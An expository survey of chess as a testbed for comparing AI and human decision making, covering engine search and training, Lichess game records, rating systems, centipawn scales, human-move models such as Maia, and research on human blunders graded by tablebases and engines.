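# Chess as a testbed for comparing AI and human decision making

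## Engines, game records and ratings

Chess is a board game for two players with no element of chance. Both players see the whole position, they move in turn, and the game ends in a win or a draw. Psychologists and computer scientists have experimented with it for decades. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, note that both fields have called it their drosophila, after the fruit fly that geneticists breed in laboratories. Chess appeals to researchers today because it combines three things that rarely occur together. Computer programs play it far better than any person does, websites hold move-by-move records of billions of games between people, and almost every regular player has a rating, a number that sums up past results and predicts future ones. Researchers use these to study where people make mistakes, whether AI systems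 decide as people do, and whether a system can match the choices of a person at a given level of skill.

### How an engine chooses a move

An engine is a program that chooses chess moves in order to win. The two most important for research are Stockfish, which usually wins the computer championships, and Leela Chess Zero (Leela). Volunteers develop both, and anyone can download them. Each has an evaluation, which assigns a number to how promising a position looks, and a search, which examines sequences of future moves before the engine chooses a move.

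Stockfish's developers explain search through the textbook method, minimax. Suppose White has two candidate moves. After the first, Black has two replies, which lead to positions evaluated at +3 and −5, where positive numbers favour White. After the second, Black's replies lead to +0.5 and +1. Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so the first move is worth −5 and the second +0.5, and White should play the second. An engine applies the same rule many moves deep, assuming each side picks its best move at every turn. One move by one player is a ply, and the depth of a search is the number of plies it looks ahead.

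The number of possible positions limits how deeply an engine can search. White has 20 legal moves at the start of the game and usually more later on, and each extra ply multiplies the total. The Stockfish developers estimate that an engine evaluating millions of positions per second would reach a depth of only perhaps 8 to 10 if it examined every position. Alpha-beta search saves a good deal of work without changing the result. In the example above, once the engine has established that the second move guarantees +0.5, it can reject the first move as soon as it finds a reply worth −5, and skip Black's other replies. Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts. It drops branches that look poor, searches doubtful ones less deeply, and searches forcing lines such as checks more deeply than the rest. At a depth of 50, version 15.1 considered about one and a half moves per ply on average. As a result,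 it sometimes overlooks a short forced checkmate that plain minimax would have found. So "depth 15" in a research paper does not mean that the engine examined every possible line for 15 plies.

A second style of engine dates from 2017, when *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described DeepMind's AlphaZero. Its neural network takes a position and returns a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The engine uses Monte Carlo tree search to simulate a series of continuations from the current position. At each step, a simulation favours moves to which the policy gives a high probability, moves whose continuations have scored well so far, and moves that earlier simulations have seldom tried. When time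 runs out, the engine chooses a move according to how often the simulations visited each one.

AlphaZero examined about 80 thousand positions per second, while Stockfish examined about 70 million. Silver and colleagues called AlphaZero's selectiveness "arguably a more 'human-like' approach to search". They were describing how few lines the program examines. Researchers can test separately whether it chooses the moves that people choose.

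### Where the programs get their knowledge

AlphaZero began with the rules of chess and random numbers in its network. It learned by self-play, that is, from games against itself, and saw no human games at all. After each game the training procedure compared the network's outputs with what had actually happened and adjusted the network to reduce an error of the following form:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

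Here z is the result of the game and v is the value the network predicted, so the first term penalises inaccurate predictions. In the second term, p is the network's policy before the search, and π is the distribution of moves the search produced after its simulations. This term pulls p towards π. The third term keeps the network's parameters, θ, from growing too large. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from, and the cycle repeats.

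Training by self-play is fast with enough hardware. DeepMind used 5,000 specialised processors to generate games, and AlphaZero overtook the then-current version of Stockfish after four hours. In a 100-game match, it won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, note that some people later contested the match conditions, but nobody disputes that the method produces very strong chess. Leela is an open-source recreation of AlphaZero, and volunteers supplied its computing power. Generating the games takes by far the most computing power, so Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, skipped that step and trained a newer Leela network on stored games from an earlier self-play run, which also included no human games.

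Until 2020, Stockfish evaluated positions with a long formula in which human experts had written down what each piece is worth and how much its position relative to the others adds or subtracts. The developers tuned the formula by playing enormous numbers of test games. In August 2020, Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* presented a small neural network as an alternative to the formula. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A chess move changes only a little of the board, so the program needs to recompute only part of the network. The network learned from millions of positions that an engine had searched and scored. In the first large test, of 60,000 games, it made Stockfish about 93 rating points stronger.

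Since then, Stockfish's training data has come increasingly from Leela. The developers trained Stockfish 14 on billions of positions evaluated by Leela and billions evaluated by Stockfish. They removed the hand-written formula in Stockfish 16.1. They trained Stockfish 18 on over 100 billion positions evaluated by Leela, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, on hundreds of billions, all rescored by a strong Leela network. The Stockfish of 2026 therefore gets most of its judgement from self-play indirectly, through Leela. Readers can't tell from the name alone which Stockfish a study used. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, for instance, used the hand-written formula.

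A third kind of program, the human-move model, is a network that predicts what a person would play, whether or not the move is good. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg built the best-known one, Maia, by taking an AlphaZero-type network and training its policy to predict the next move in a human game instead of the outcome of a search. They trained nine versions, one for each band of 100 rating points from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. They left out the search because they found it made the predictions worse. Monroe and colleagues trained the latest version, Maia-3, on human games from January 2023 to July 2025. This single model takes the players' ratings as an input so that its predictions change with skill, a method called skill conditioning.

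### Why the yardstick should not come from the players

Studying human error requires a standard of correct play that doesn't depend on human habits. If researchers graded moves with a model trained to predict human moves, the grades would measure how typical each move is. A mistake that almost everybody makes would score well, and a strong move that nobody finds would count as an error. An engine trained only through self-play avoids this problem because it doesn't learn from human games.

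Silver and colleagues took the twelve most common human openings, each of which appears more than 100,000 times in an online database, and found that AlphaZero had played all of them frequently during its training. Because AlphaZero had no human games to copy, the overlap is some evidence that centuries of human trial and error had arrived at good moves.

An engine's independence is a matter of degree, however. The old Stockfish formula started from human opinions about what a good position looks like, though search and the developers' testing of changes in play corrected many of them. The present Stockfish doesn't rely on those opinions, but its network was trained on Leela's evaluations, so the two engines are no longer independent of each other. Checking a Stockfish evaluation against Leela therefore gives only partly independent confirmation.

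Even an independent measure of move quality may be wrong. Anderson and colleagues point out that an engine may rank one move above another when both lead to the same result, under perfect play and in practice. Choosing the lower-ranked move is then hard to call an error. They argue that any rule that uses engine scores to identify errors will mix the player's mistakes with the engine's peculiarities.

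Under best play by both sides, every chess position is a win for White, a win for Black, or a draw. This is the position's true value, and a move is an error in the strict sense if it worsens that value for the player who makes it, for example by turning a win into a draw. Nobody can compute the true value of most positions. But when only a few pieces remain, a computer can start from finished positions, such as checkmates, and work backwards until it has the value of every position with that many pieces. The result is a tablebase, whose values are exact and involve no human judgement. Anderson and colleagues used one covering all positions with up to six pieces, including kings and pawns. Seven-piece tablebases exist, and the one they mention needed more than a hundred terabytes of storage.

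The tablebase is also a rather coarse measure of error, because it ranks two moves as equal if both preserve a draw, even when one sets the opponent a problem that most people fail to solve. A practical player would prefer that move. Anderson and colleagues considered a softer definition of error that accounts for this, but kept the strict one for its clarity.

### What the game records contain

Most of the human moves in this research come from Lichess, a free chess website that publishes its rated games for download. By June 2026 Lichess had released 7,949,495,674 rated games of standard chess, going back to January 2013, and was adding between 80 and 100 million a month. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg got about 50 usable positions from each game. At a similar rate, the whole archive would hold hundreds of billions of individual decisions.

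Each record includes the players' names and ratings, the date and time, the time control (how long each player has for the game), the opening, every move, the result and how the game ended. Records since April 2017 also include the time left on the player's clock after each move, to the second. The time a player spent on a move is the drop between their consecutive clock readings, plus any seconds the time control adds per move. About 6% of the games also include a Stockfish evaluation after every move.

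Lichess's sample game record shows how engine evaluations, clock times and ratings can be used together to study mistakes. Before White's eleventh move, the evaluation is −0.12, close to level. White spends four seconds, moves a knight, and the evaluation falls to −3.15. One move later, Black gives back nearly all of the advantage. On the thirteenth move White, with two seconds left, makes another large mistake, and then loses on time. A program can extract serious errors like these three from billions of games, each with a clock reading and a rating attached.

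The 6% of games with evaluations are not a random sample. Lichess computes evaluations when a player asks for an analysis, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg explain, and people presumably ask more often about games that went badly or that they cared about. Researchers who need an evaluation for every game have to run the engine themselves. The archive also has faults. Some players could play rated games against themselves before March 2016, many evaluations from July and August 2020 may be wrong in the opening moves, and some games from March 2021 have the wrong result because a fire at a data centre caused a database outage.

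Researchers rarely use the records whole. The usual filters remove four things.

Researchers first remove the opening moves, because players recite them from memory and a model could score well by memorising the popular ones. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg dropped the first 10 plies of each game. Monroe and colleagues tested on a set of 884,049 positions whose compilers had already dropped the first 10 moves.

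Lichess sorts games by time limit into HyperBullet (30 seconds per player), Bullet (1 minute), Blitz (3 to 8 minutes), Rapid (8 to 15 minutes) and Classical (longer). McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg excluded HyperBullet and Bullet games, reasoning that players in them often care more about the clock than about the quality of their moves.

For the same reason, they excluded any move made with under 30 seconds left, since such moves can be close to random. Monroe and colleagues cut off each game in their test set once either player falls below 30 seconds. These filters raise a model's measured accuracy by removing some of the most error-prone decisions people make. The accuracy figures in this literature therefore apply to players who had at least a little time to think.

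Finally, the records include moves that no human chose. Lichess labels accounts that play through its programming interface as bots, so researchers can leave them out. Cheats are harder to exclude. A person who secretly copies an engine's moves appears in the records as a strong human who often agrees with engines, and this agreement is what researchers are trying to measure. Lichess runs systems to detect cheating, and McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg judge that its database is "virtually entirely composed of genuine human games". They don't estimate how many cheats escape detection, and it is hard to see how anyone could, since those cheats' play looks human.

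### Ratings

Most chess ratings descend from the system of Arpad Elo, a physicist who devised it in the middle of the twentieth century. A win counts as one point, a draw as half a point and a loss as zero. If one player's rating exceeds the other's by D points, the higher-rated player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

For a player with a 400-point lead, E is 1/(1 + 10^(−1)) = 1/1.1, or about 0.91. Over 100 games that player should score about 91 points, perhaps through 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. The formula gives only the expected total, not the number of wins and draws. A lead of 200 points gives an E of 0.76, and equal ratings give 0.5.

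After each game, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score), where K is a constant that the organisers choose. With K at 20, a player rated 400 points above the opponent gains 1.8 points for winning and loses 18.2 for losing. Errors in a rating therefore shrink as the player completes more games.

The formula uses only the difference D, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would not change any prediction. A rating therefore has meaning only within a pool of players linked by games, directly or through common opponents, and a 1500 on one website need not equal a 1500 on another. On Lichess, a player has a separate rating for each speed of game. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the mean rating on Lichess was 1525, with 5% of players below 1000 and 10% above 2000. For international tournament play, Anderson and colleagues put most amateurs between 1000 and 2000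 and the world's best players above 2500 or 2600, and report that usually fewer than five people are rated above 2800.

Engines are now too strong for the human rating scale. Stockfish's developers say that rating their program on it has become almost impossible, because a person would have to play enough games to get at least a few draws and wins. Under the rating formula, a lead of 1,000 points gives an expected score of 0.997, so the human would average about a third of a point per hundred games, and a usable estimate would take thousands of games. Some lists rate Stockfish above 4,000, but those ratings come from games among engines.

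Lichess uses Glicko-2, a later system by the statistician Mark Glickman. An Elo rating doesn't show how uncertain it is, whether the player has played ten games or ten thousand. Glicko-2 adds two numbers to the rating. The rating deviation measures the rating's uncertainty. It shrinks as the player completes games and grows again during a long absence, and the player's true strength should lie within two deviations of the rating about 95% of the time. The volatility measures how erratic the player's results have been, and a high volatility makes the deviation grow faster. A new player's rating can therefore change sharply while an established player's barely moves. In Lichess's sample game record, the loser drops 4 points and the winner gains 1, whereas under Elo, with the same K for both players, the two changes would be equal and opposite.

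The WhiteElo and BlackElo fields in the Lichess files contain Glicko-2 ratings, despite their names. The sample record gives each rating without its deviation, so researchers who sort players into 100-point bands can't tell from the record alone which ratings are settled and which are still uncertain. Lichess also uses Glicko-2 to rate chess puzzles, treating each attempt as a game between the person and the puzzle. The resulting ratings, which cover over six million puzzles, indicate how hard people find them.

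A single rating can't describe everything about a player, and two people with the same rating may play quite different chess. Anderson and colleagues defend using a single number on the ground that ratings predict results so well in practice.

### Centipawns and the chance of winning

Engines report evaluations in pawns or centipawns (hundredths of a pawn). An evaluation of +100 centipawns used to mean an advantage of about one extra pawn. The simplest measure of a human move is its centipawn loss, which is how far its evaluation falls below that of the engine's best move. White's eleventh move in the sample game had a centipawn loss of about 303.

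In December 2022, with version 15.1, Stockfish's developers stopped tying its evaluations to the value of a pawn and defined +1.00 as a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. Nearly all the other games from such a position are draws, and an evaluation of 0.00 means an almost certain draw. The new scale gives somewhat smaller numbers than the old one. A study that defines a blunder (a serious mistake) as a loss of a fixed number of centipawns will therefore find slightly fewer blunders with a newer Stockfish than with an older one, even if both versions judge the positions alike.

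There is a deeper problem with counting centipawns, which Lichess illustrates with a loss of 300. In a level position that is a disaster. For a player who is already winning easily, it hardly matters. Researchers and websites therefore tend to convert evaluations into chances of winning. For an evaluation of c centipawns Lichess uses a formula that simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368208 × c))

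A level position comes out at 50%, so the scale in effect treats a draw as half a win. Losing 300 centipawns from a level position lowers a player's expected score from 50% to about 25%, but losing 300 from +1,000 lowers it only from 97.5% to about 93%. The curve has the same shape as Elo's, so the two scales can be roughly compared. An advantage of 100 centipawns raises the expected score to 59%, about as much as a rating lead of 64 points does.

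Lichess fitted its curve to games between players rated around 2300. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg made a table from the Lichess archive by rounding each evaluation to the nearest 10 centipawns and counting how often the player went on to win. They then defined a blunder as a move that lowers the chance of winning by 10 percentage points or more. In both conversions, the engine judges which move is better, and human results determine how much the difference matters. A player rated 2300 who wins a knight will nearly always win the game, but a beginner may well lose the knight back, so a curve from strong players probably exaggerates how much a beginner's mistake lowers the chance of winning.

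No version of the scale measures difficulty. According to Lichess, Stockfish can assess how sound a move is but not how hard it was to find. A player who recaptures a queen and a player who finds a ten-move combination may both show a loss of zero.

### What makes chess a model system

Biologists study fruit flies because the flies breed fast and are easy to count, and they hope the genetics applies to other species. Two groups of researchers have described what a comparable model system for human decisions would need.

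Anderson and colleagues name three conditions for studying error. The records must cover a very large number of decisions and capture the context of each as thoroughly as possible. The task must be hard even for highly skilled people. And an algorithm must be able to determine whether each possible choice was correct.

Chess easily meets the condition on the number of decisions. It also provides good context by the standards of behavioural data, since game records can include the whole board, the clock and both ratings, though not which moves the player considered and rejected, or whether the player was tired or cared about the result. The decisions are difficult enough, as even the world's best players make mistakes at a noticeable rate in simple-looking positions with six pieces or fewer. The condition on correct answers is the hardest to meet, and chess meets it in full only where a tablebase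 applies. Elsewhere, an engine gives a very good estimate with no guarantee that it is correct. The conditions therefore conflict somewhat, because the positions with guaranteed answers all come from the last phase of the game, while the middle of the game, where human play is most varied, has only estimates.

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted to imitate people, so their requirements for a task differ. AI must already be superhuman at the task, so that its ability doesn't limit the level of human skill it can match. Like Anderson and colleagues, they also want a large and detailed record of decisions in context, and they want those decisions to come from people of widely different ability.

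Definitive superhuman play in chess has been dated to 2005, and engines have kept improving since. The game records come from Lichess, whose players range from people who have barely learned the moves to the world champion, with ratings that roughly indicate each player's strength. Players cluster in the middle of this range, so Monroe and colleagues re-sampled their training games to give every skill level equal weight. With billions of games to draw on, there are still plenty from the weakest and strongest players. Predicting human moves requires only records of what people played, so the correct moves need not be known.

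### Behavioural alignment

Two decision makers can have the same overall score and still make different decisions, and much of the later work builds on this idea. Suppose a person and a program each sort 100 cases into yes and no, and each gets 80 right. They may have failed on the same 20 cases, or on two entirely different sets of 20, in which case they gave opposite answers on 40 of the 100. Their scores are the same either way. Similarly, an engine weakened until it wins half its games against players rated 1500 matches those players' overall results, but it might still choose moves that none of them would consider.

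McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg insist on comparing people and machines one decision at a time. Behavioural alignment, in this sense, is agreement between an AI system's individual choices and people's. The usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the program's top move is the one the human played. No program can reach 100 per cent, because two people of the same rating often choose different moves in the same position, and a program that names a single move can't match both. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also look for accuracy that peaks at the intended rating, because the program should match players at that level better than stronger or weaker ones.

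In AI safety, "alignment" usually means that a system pursues the goals its developers or users intend. Behavioural alignment means that a program makes the moves a person would make, whether or not they serve that person's goals. If a beginner is about to give away a queen, a behaviourally aligned program gives it away too, even though the beginner doesn't want to lose it.

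## Human error measured against perfect play and stronger engines

To study when people make mistakes, researchers can grade a large number of human moves against a standard of correct play and look for what the bad moves have in common. Anderson and colleagues did this with the strictest standard, a tablebase covering every position with up to six pieces. Most other researchers grade moves with an engine, which works in any position but is sometimes wrong.

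### Blunders in solved positions

Anderson and colleagues started from about 200 million games on the Free Internet Chess Server, where amateurs play, and about 1 million tournament games between the world's strongest players. They extracted the positions with six pieces or fewer and looked up the result of every legal move under perfect play. They counted a move as a blunder if it worsened the result. They left out positions where no blunder was possible, either because the player to move was already losing or because every legal move kept the result. That left 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 top-level ones.

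"Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection" examines how the risk of a blunder depends on the player's skill, the time left on the clock and the difficulty of the position. Skill and time come from the game records. Difficulty is measured by "blunder potential", which is intended to make sense outside chess too. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n, the chance that a player who moved at random would blunder.

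People do far better than that, and a simple model describes how much better. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any particular sound move as any particular blunder. The n − b sound moves then have a combined weight of c(n − b), the blunders have a combined weight of b, and the chance of a blunder is

b / (c(n − b) + b)

The value of c that best fits the data is about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the top players. In a position with 20 legal moves, 15 of them blunders, a random player blunders 75% of the time. The formula gives 15/(15 × 5 + 15), or about 17%, for an amateur and 15/(100 × 5 + 15), or about 3%, for a top player. The formula follows the general shape of the observed blunder rates well, with only one adjustable number for each group of players.

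The blunder rate generally rose with the number of blunders available. In positions with only one sound move, it rose with the number of alternatives, even though the sound move is often obvious, such as the only way to recapture a piece.

### Difficulty, skill and time

Blunder rates fall smoothly as ratings rise, but they depend much more on the position. On the amateur server, players rated 1200 facing any given level of blunder potential blundered less often than players rated 1800 facing a level 0.2 higher. An extra 0.2 of blunder potential therefore outweighed a 600-point rating advantage, which gives an expected score of about 0.97 per game. The formula helps to explain this. With c at 15, each 0.2 increase in potential more than doubles the blunder rate, from 1.6% at 0.2 to 4.3% at 0.4, 9.1% at 0.6 and 21% at 0.8. Even players rated 2700 blundered more often in positions with a potential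 of 0.9 than players rated 1200 did at 0.3.

Anderson and colleagues connect this finding to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to attribute people's performance to their traits and overlook their situation. Skill still matters in chess, because small differences in the risk of error add up over the many decisions in a game. The result also depends on the range of positions studied, which ran from almost safe to almost hopeless. A study of positions that were all about equally dangerous would have found a larger role for skill.

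In games with three minutes per player, the blunder rate hardly changed until about 10 seconds remained, and then rose steeply. With 10 seconds left, it ranged from about 5% to 7.5% depending on rating. As the clock approached zero, it was close to 11% for players of all ratings, so skill helped least when time was shortest. Players also blundered more on moves they thought about for longer: about 4% of the time on nearly instant moves, and over 8% when they took more than three seconds. This is presumably because players slow down when they are unsure, and the extra seconds don't make up for their uncertainty.

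A few positions recurred thousands of times, so players of different strengths could be compared on the same decision. In several of these positions, rating made no difference. In several others, which Anderson and colleagues call skill-anomalous, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. The stronger players in these examples weren't taking a calculated risk, because they had a forced win and there was so little material left that the worst possible result was a draw. Haste doesn't seem to explain the blunders either. The pattern held when the analysis kept only players who had at least 10 seconds left and had thought for longer than the median, though the median was just 0.735 seconds.

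An improving chess player may pick up a rule of thumb that fails in a particular ending, much as children learning English first say "spoke", then switch to "speaked" once they learn the rule for past tenses, and later go back to "spoke". Anderson and colleagues expect the error rate to fall again at even higher ratings, but they had too few strong players in these positions to check.

### Predicting the blunder

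They then used decision trees, which classify cases through a series of yes-or-no tests, to predict which decisions were blunders. The dataset contained 600,000 decisions from the most common positions, and half were blunders, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Blunder potential alone | 73% |
| All the measures of difficulty | 75% |
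| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Time remaining | 53% |
| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Adding ratings and time to a model that already included the measures of difficulty did not improve its predictions. Results for the tournament games were similar, with an accuracy of 77%.

People did worse than the model on a version of this task. In an online quiz, 720 chess players saw pairs of positions, together with the ratings and clock times, and had to say in which of the two White had blundered. They were right in 69% of about 6,000 answers, compared with 79% for the model. The model had some advantage, because its main input came from a tablebase and included the number of wrong moves, while the players had to judge the positions from their own knowledge of chess.

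In one of two further tests that held difficulty constant, Anderson and colleagues compared only positions with the same number of legal moves and the same number of blunders among them. The best predictor of whether a player would blunder was then how many good and bad replies the opponent would have, which gave 70% accuracy on average. Where only one move was sound, players blundered more if the blunders were hard for the opponent to punish, which makes sense because such blunders are also hard to recognise. Where only one move was a blunder, players blundered less if it was hard to punish, and the researchers do not explain why.

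The other test held the exact position fixed, using the 25 positions with more than 500 blunders each. Rating alone predicted blunders with 62% accuracy, time alone with 54%, and the two together with 63%. Skill therefore does help to predict a single decision when differences between positions don't obscure its effect.

They also found that the blunder rate can vary with how the position arose, which none of these measures includes, although under the rules that history almost never changes the best move. In more than 10% of common positions, the blunder rate differed by at least 5 percentage points depending on which of two moves the opponent had just played, and in more than 1% it differed by at least 20 points. The last few moves may have drawn the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, or they may indicate whether the player had understood the position in the first place.

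### Grading moves with an engine

Most of a chess game is played with far more than six pieces on the board, where an engine has to grade the moves. In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) used engine grades to rate players by the quality of their moves instead of their results. They ran Rybka 3, a leading engine of the time, to depth 13 and recorded its evaluations of the move played and nearly every other legal move. The alternatives matter because a person is more likely to find the best move when it stands out than when four others are almost as good.

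Their model describes a player with two numbers. A move that is worse than the best one by an amount δ receives the weight

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

The player's sensitivity is s, and a low s means the player notices small differences between moves. Consistency is c (unrelated to the c in the blunder formula), and a high c means the player rarely chooses a clearly inferior move. If the best move has probability p₀, a move with weight y has probability p₀^(1/y), and p₀ is set so that all the probabilities add up to one. Regan and Haworth first shrink the differences between moves in lopsided positions, where gaining or losing a pawn matters little.

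Suppose a level position has only two legal moves, one half a pawn worse than the other. With the fitted values of s and c, a player rated 2700 chooses the worse move about one time in six, and a player rated 1600 about one time in four.

They fitted the model to tournament games between players whose ratings were both close to the same round number. Some of the results for 2006 to 2009 are as follows:

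| Rating | Moves matching the engine's first choice | Average error, in pawns after shrinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2700 | 56.3% | 0.056 |
| 2400 | 51.8% | 0.074 |
| 2000 | 46.1% | 0.115 |
| 1600 | 42.9% | 0.137 |

Ratings and move quality thus correlate closely, although they come from different information. This let Regan and Haworth test a common complaint among chess players that ratings have become inflated. If they had, players rated 2500 today would make worse moves than players rated 2500 in the past. The sensitivity of 2500-rated players was practically unchanged, at 0.091 for 1976–1979, 0.092 for 1991–1994 and 0.093 for 2006–2009.

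The same fit can be used in reverse to take a player's moves at one event and find the rating at which people usually play that well. Regan, Macieja and Haworth call this an Intrinsic Performance Rating in *Understanding distributions of chess performances*, which also reports further evidence that ratings have held steady since the 1970s. Regan also applies the model to accusations of cheating, where it helps to know how many mistakes an unaided player of a given rating would normally make.

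According to Regan's lecture slides, also titled *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, the engine needs to be only 200 to 400 rating points stronger than the players it grades. At depth 13, Rybka 3 probably played at about 2650 to 2700, so by that rule it was strong enough to grade players rated up to roughly 2450. Its grades for elite players are doubtful, since it may have marked some of them down for calculating further than it did. This weakens the conclusion about inflation less, because the same engine graded all three periods.

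McIlroy-Young, Kleinberg and colleagues used engine grades to train networks that predict blunders. These networks are separate from Maia, the paper's better-known model, which predicts human moves. They counted a move as a blunder if it lowered the player's winning chances by at least 10 percentage points. They trained the networks on 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves from Lichess and tested them on 9 million of each.

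The best neural network distinguished blunders from other moves with 67.7% accuracy when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given the players' ratings, the clock times and an engine's evaluation of the position. A random forest, a standard method that combines many decision trees, reached 56.4% and 63.0% with the same two sets of inputs.

The network's 71.7% is lower than the 75% that Anderson and colleagues got with a few simple measures, but its task was harder because it covered whole games and the inputs did not include how many of the available moves were blunders. The extra inputs added four points, whereas ratings and time had added nothing in the tablebase study. Some of that gain may come from the engine's evaluation, so it can't all be attributed to skill and time.

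McIlroy-Young and colleagues also trained networks to predict whether more than 10% of the people who reached a position had blundered in it. The best network was right 76.9% of the time on a test set split evenly between positions above and below that threshold. They suggest that this was easier than predicting individual blunders because grouping decisions reduces noise. Plenty of noise must remain, though, because some positions appeared as few as 11 times, and two blunders were enough to put those over 10%. Nearly all the positions came from early or late in the game, because positions in the middle seldom recur.

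McIlroy-Young and colleagues found that networks specialised for predicting blunders did far better at it than their model for predicting human moves. *Otter* (2026), which presents a newer human-move model, gives the rarity of any particular blunder as a reason. A model trained to name the most likely move will usually name a sensible one, even when the player is about to make a serious mistake. The paper treats this as a limitation of all earlier human-move models.

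### Using graded moves to measure something else

Economists have used engine grades of chess moves to study how working conditions affect thinking. Few other skilled jobs produce thousands of decisions that can be graded by a common standard.

For *Indoor Air Quality and Strategic Decision Making* (2023), Künn, Palacios and Pestel installed air sensors at three German tournaments between 2017 and 2019 and used Stockfish to grade about 30,000 moves by 121 players in 609 games. The players returned to the same room at the same time of day for seven rounds over eight weeks, while the air changed for reasons outside their control. The researchers could therefore compare each player's moves across rounds with different air quality. When fine particles rose by 10 micrograms per cubic metre, the probability of a meaningful error rose by 2.1 percentage points, a 26.3% increase over the average of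 roughly 8 errors per 100 moves. The mistakes also became 10.8% larger, according to MIT News.

Air pollution harmed play most shortly before move 40, when players were running out of time. The main rival explanation is that something else about polluted days, such as a stressful drive through traffic, made people play worse. Künn and colleagues controlled for traffic, temperature, humidity and noise. They also found a similar pattern in Germany's top league from 2003 to 2019, including when they used only the changes in pollution caused by shifts in the wind.

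Comparing players' errors on clean and polluted days requires less accuracy from the engine than counting errors in absolute terms. If Stockfish wrongly marks certain good moves as errors, it does so on both kinds of days, and most of the bias cancels out. The bias would distort the result only if pollution also changed the kinds of positions that players reached.

When the pandemic closed tournament halls, elite players competed online from home. In *Cognitive Performance in Remote Work*, Künn, Seel and Zegners (2022) compared the quality of the same players' moves in person and online, and found that they played significantly worse online. The difference shrank over time, which is consistent with players getting used to the new setting. Comparing players with themselves removes fixed differences between them, but they had no choice about when to switch, and other things about their lives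 changed in the same months.

Engine grades also have an advantage over ratings in research on ageing. Psychologists have usually used ratings to track how chess players decline with age, and *Chess databases as a research vehicle in psychology* reviews a series of such studies. Early ones found that experts decline less than weaker players. A later analysis of German players found that experts lose more after their peak, in proportion to their earlier gains, and then level off. But a rating depends on the opposition, so it can fall because other players have improved. An engine can grade games from 1900 and 2000 by the same standard. Strittmatter, Sunde and Zegners graded a century of tournament games this way to trace how performance changes over a lifetime.

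### When an engine's verdict misleads

Anderson and colleagues avoided engines because a move can fall short of the engine's first choice without being a mistake. Regan (2016), in *A Chess Firewall at Zero?*, found a case where this distinction seems to matter a great deal. He had two leading engines, Stockfish and Komodo, analyse 1.15 million positions from games between evenly matched players, and counted every move that lost at least a pawn and a half. Such errors were more than twice as common when the engine put the player a tiny fraction of a pawn behind as when it put the player a tiny fraction ahead. Among players rated 2600 and above, they were about six times as common when the player was behind.

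Humans cannot perceive an advantage of a few hundredths of a pawn, so it is hard to see how one could affect players' nerves, let alone affect the best players most. Regan thinks the effect comes from how engines score draws. They give exactly 0.00 to many complicated positions in which both sides must keep repeating moves. A mistake from just above zero often leads to one of these positions, so the engine records a small error, but from zero or below no such draw limits the drop in evaluation, and the engine records a large one. If Regan is right, the effect should disappear in games where repetition is illegal or draws are very rare, such as Go and shogi.

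If he is right, part of what looks like a pattern in human error comes from the engine. Counting only large errors doesn't solve the problem, because a pawn and a half is already a large error. A tablebase solves it, but only for the end of the game.

The same evaluation also corresponds to different winning chances in human and engine games. According to *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (2025), a player who is at least 100 centipawns ahead after 20 moves by each side wins about 71% of the time in games between people and about 59% in games between engines. A person who gives the opponent such a lead is therefore more likely to lose than an engine that does the same.

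Even a tablebase can't account for human opponents, against whom an objectively worse move can be the better choice. A reader commenting on Regan's post gave an example from that week. Magnus Carlsen, then the world's top-ranked player, faced Loek van Wely, who was rated about 200 points lower. By this account, Carlsen accepted a worse position, and even gave up a piece, to keep the game complicated. Van Wely ran short of time, made several inaccurate moves and lost. An engine would count Carlsen's decisions as errors, though they may well have raised his chance of winning.

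This matters most when researchers compare players with different styles, or players who are ahead with players who are behind, since a losing player has good reason to gamble. It matters less for endgames in which a player lets a forced win slip, because a player who can already force a win gains nothing by making the game harder for the opponent.

### How hard a position is for people

To tell a gamble from a mistake, one would need to know how hard a position is for the person who has to play it. Barthelemy (2025), in *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans*, tries to calculate this from engine evaluations. Let Δ be the gap between the best move and the second best. His formula gives the probability that a player finds the best move as

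p = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/Δ₀))

where Δ₀ is the smallest difference the player can reliably perceive. He sets it at 100 centipawns for beginners, 50 for intermediate players and 10 for experts. The difficulty of a whole line of play is the sum of −log₂ p over its moves, measured in bits. Suppose the best move is 50 centipawns better than the next at each of eight successive plies. A beginner finds it each time with probability 0.62, which adds up to about 5.5 bits and a 2% chance of getting through the whole line. An expert's total is less than 0.1 bits, and the chance is about 95%.

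Barthelemy applied this to about 9,500 positions from 100 games at the 2023 World Rapid Championship. In 64% of them, neither side was ahead by 100 centipawns or more, and he concludes that the engine's best line from such positions is often too hard for anyone but experts to follow. But this conclusion depends largely on the values he chose for Δ₀. All the games were between elite players, and the calculation included no mistakes by beginners.

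The formula also treats a choice between two equally good moves as the hardest kind, because the player can't tell which is better, even though neither move loses anything. Measured by blunder potential, a position full of good moves is easy. Barthelemy's measure describes how hard it is to follow the engine's preferred line, not how hard it is to avoid a mistake.

The measure has some connection with human behaviour. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025), Barthelemy used a similar measure on Chess960, a form of chess in which the pieces behind the pawns start in one of 960 arrangements. People thought for longer in the arrangements that scored as more complex.

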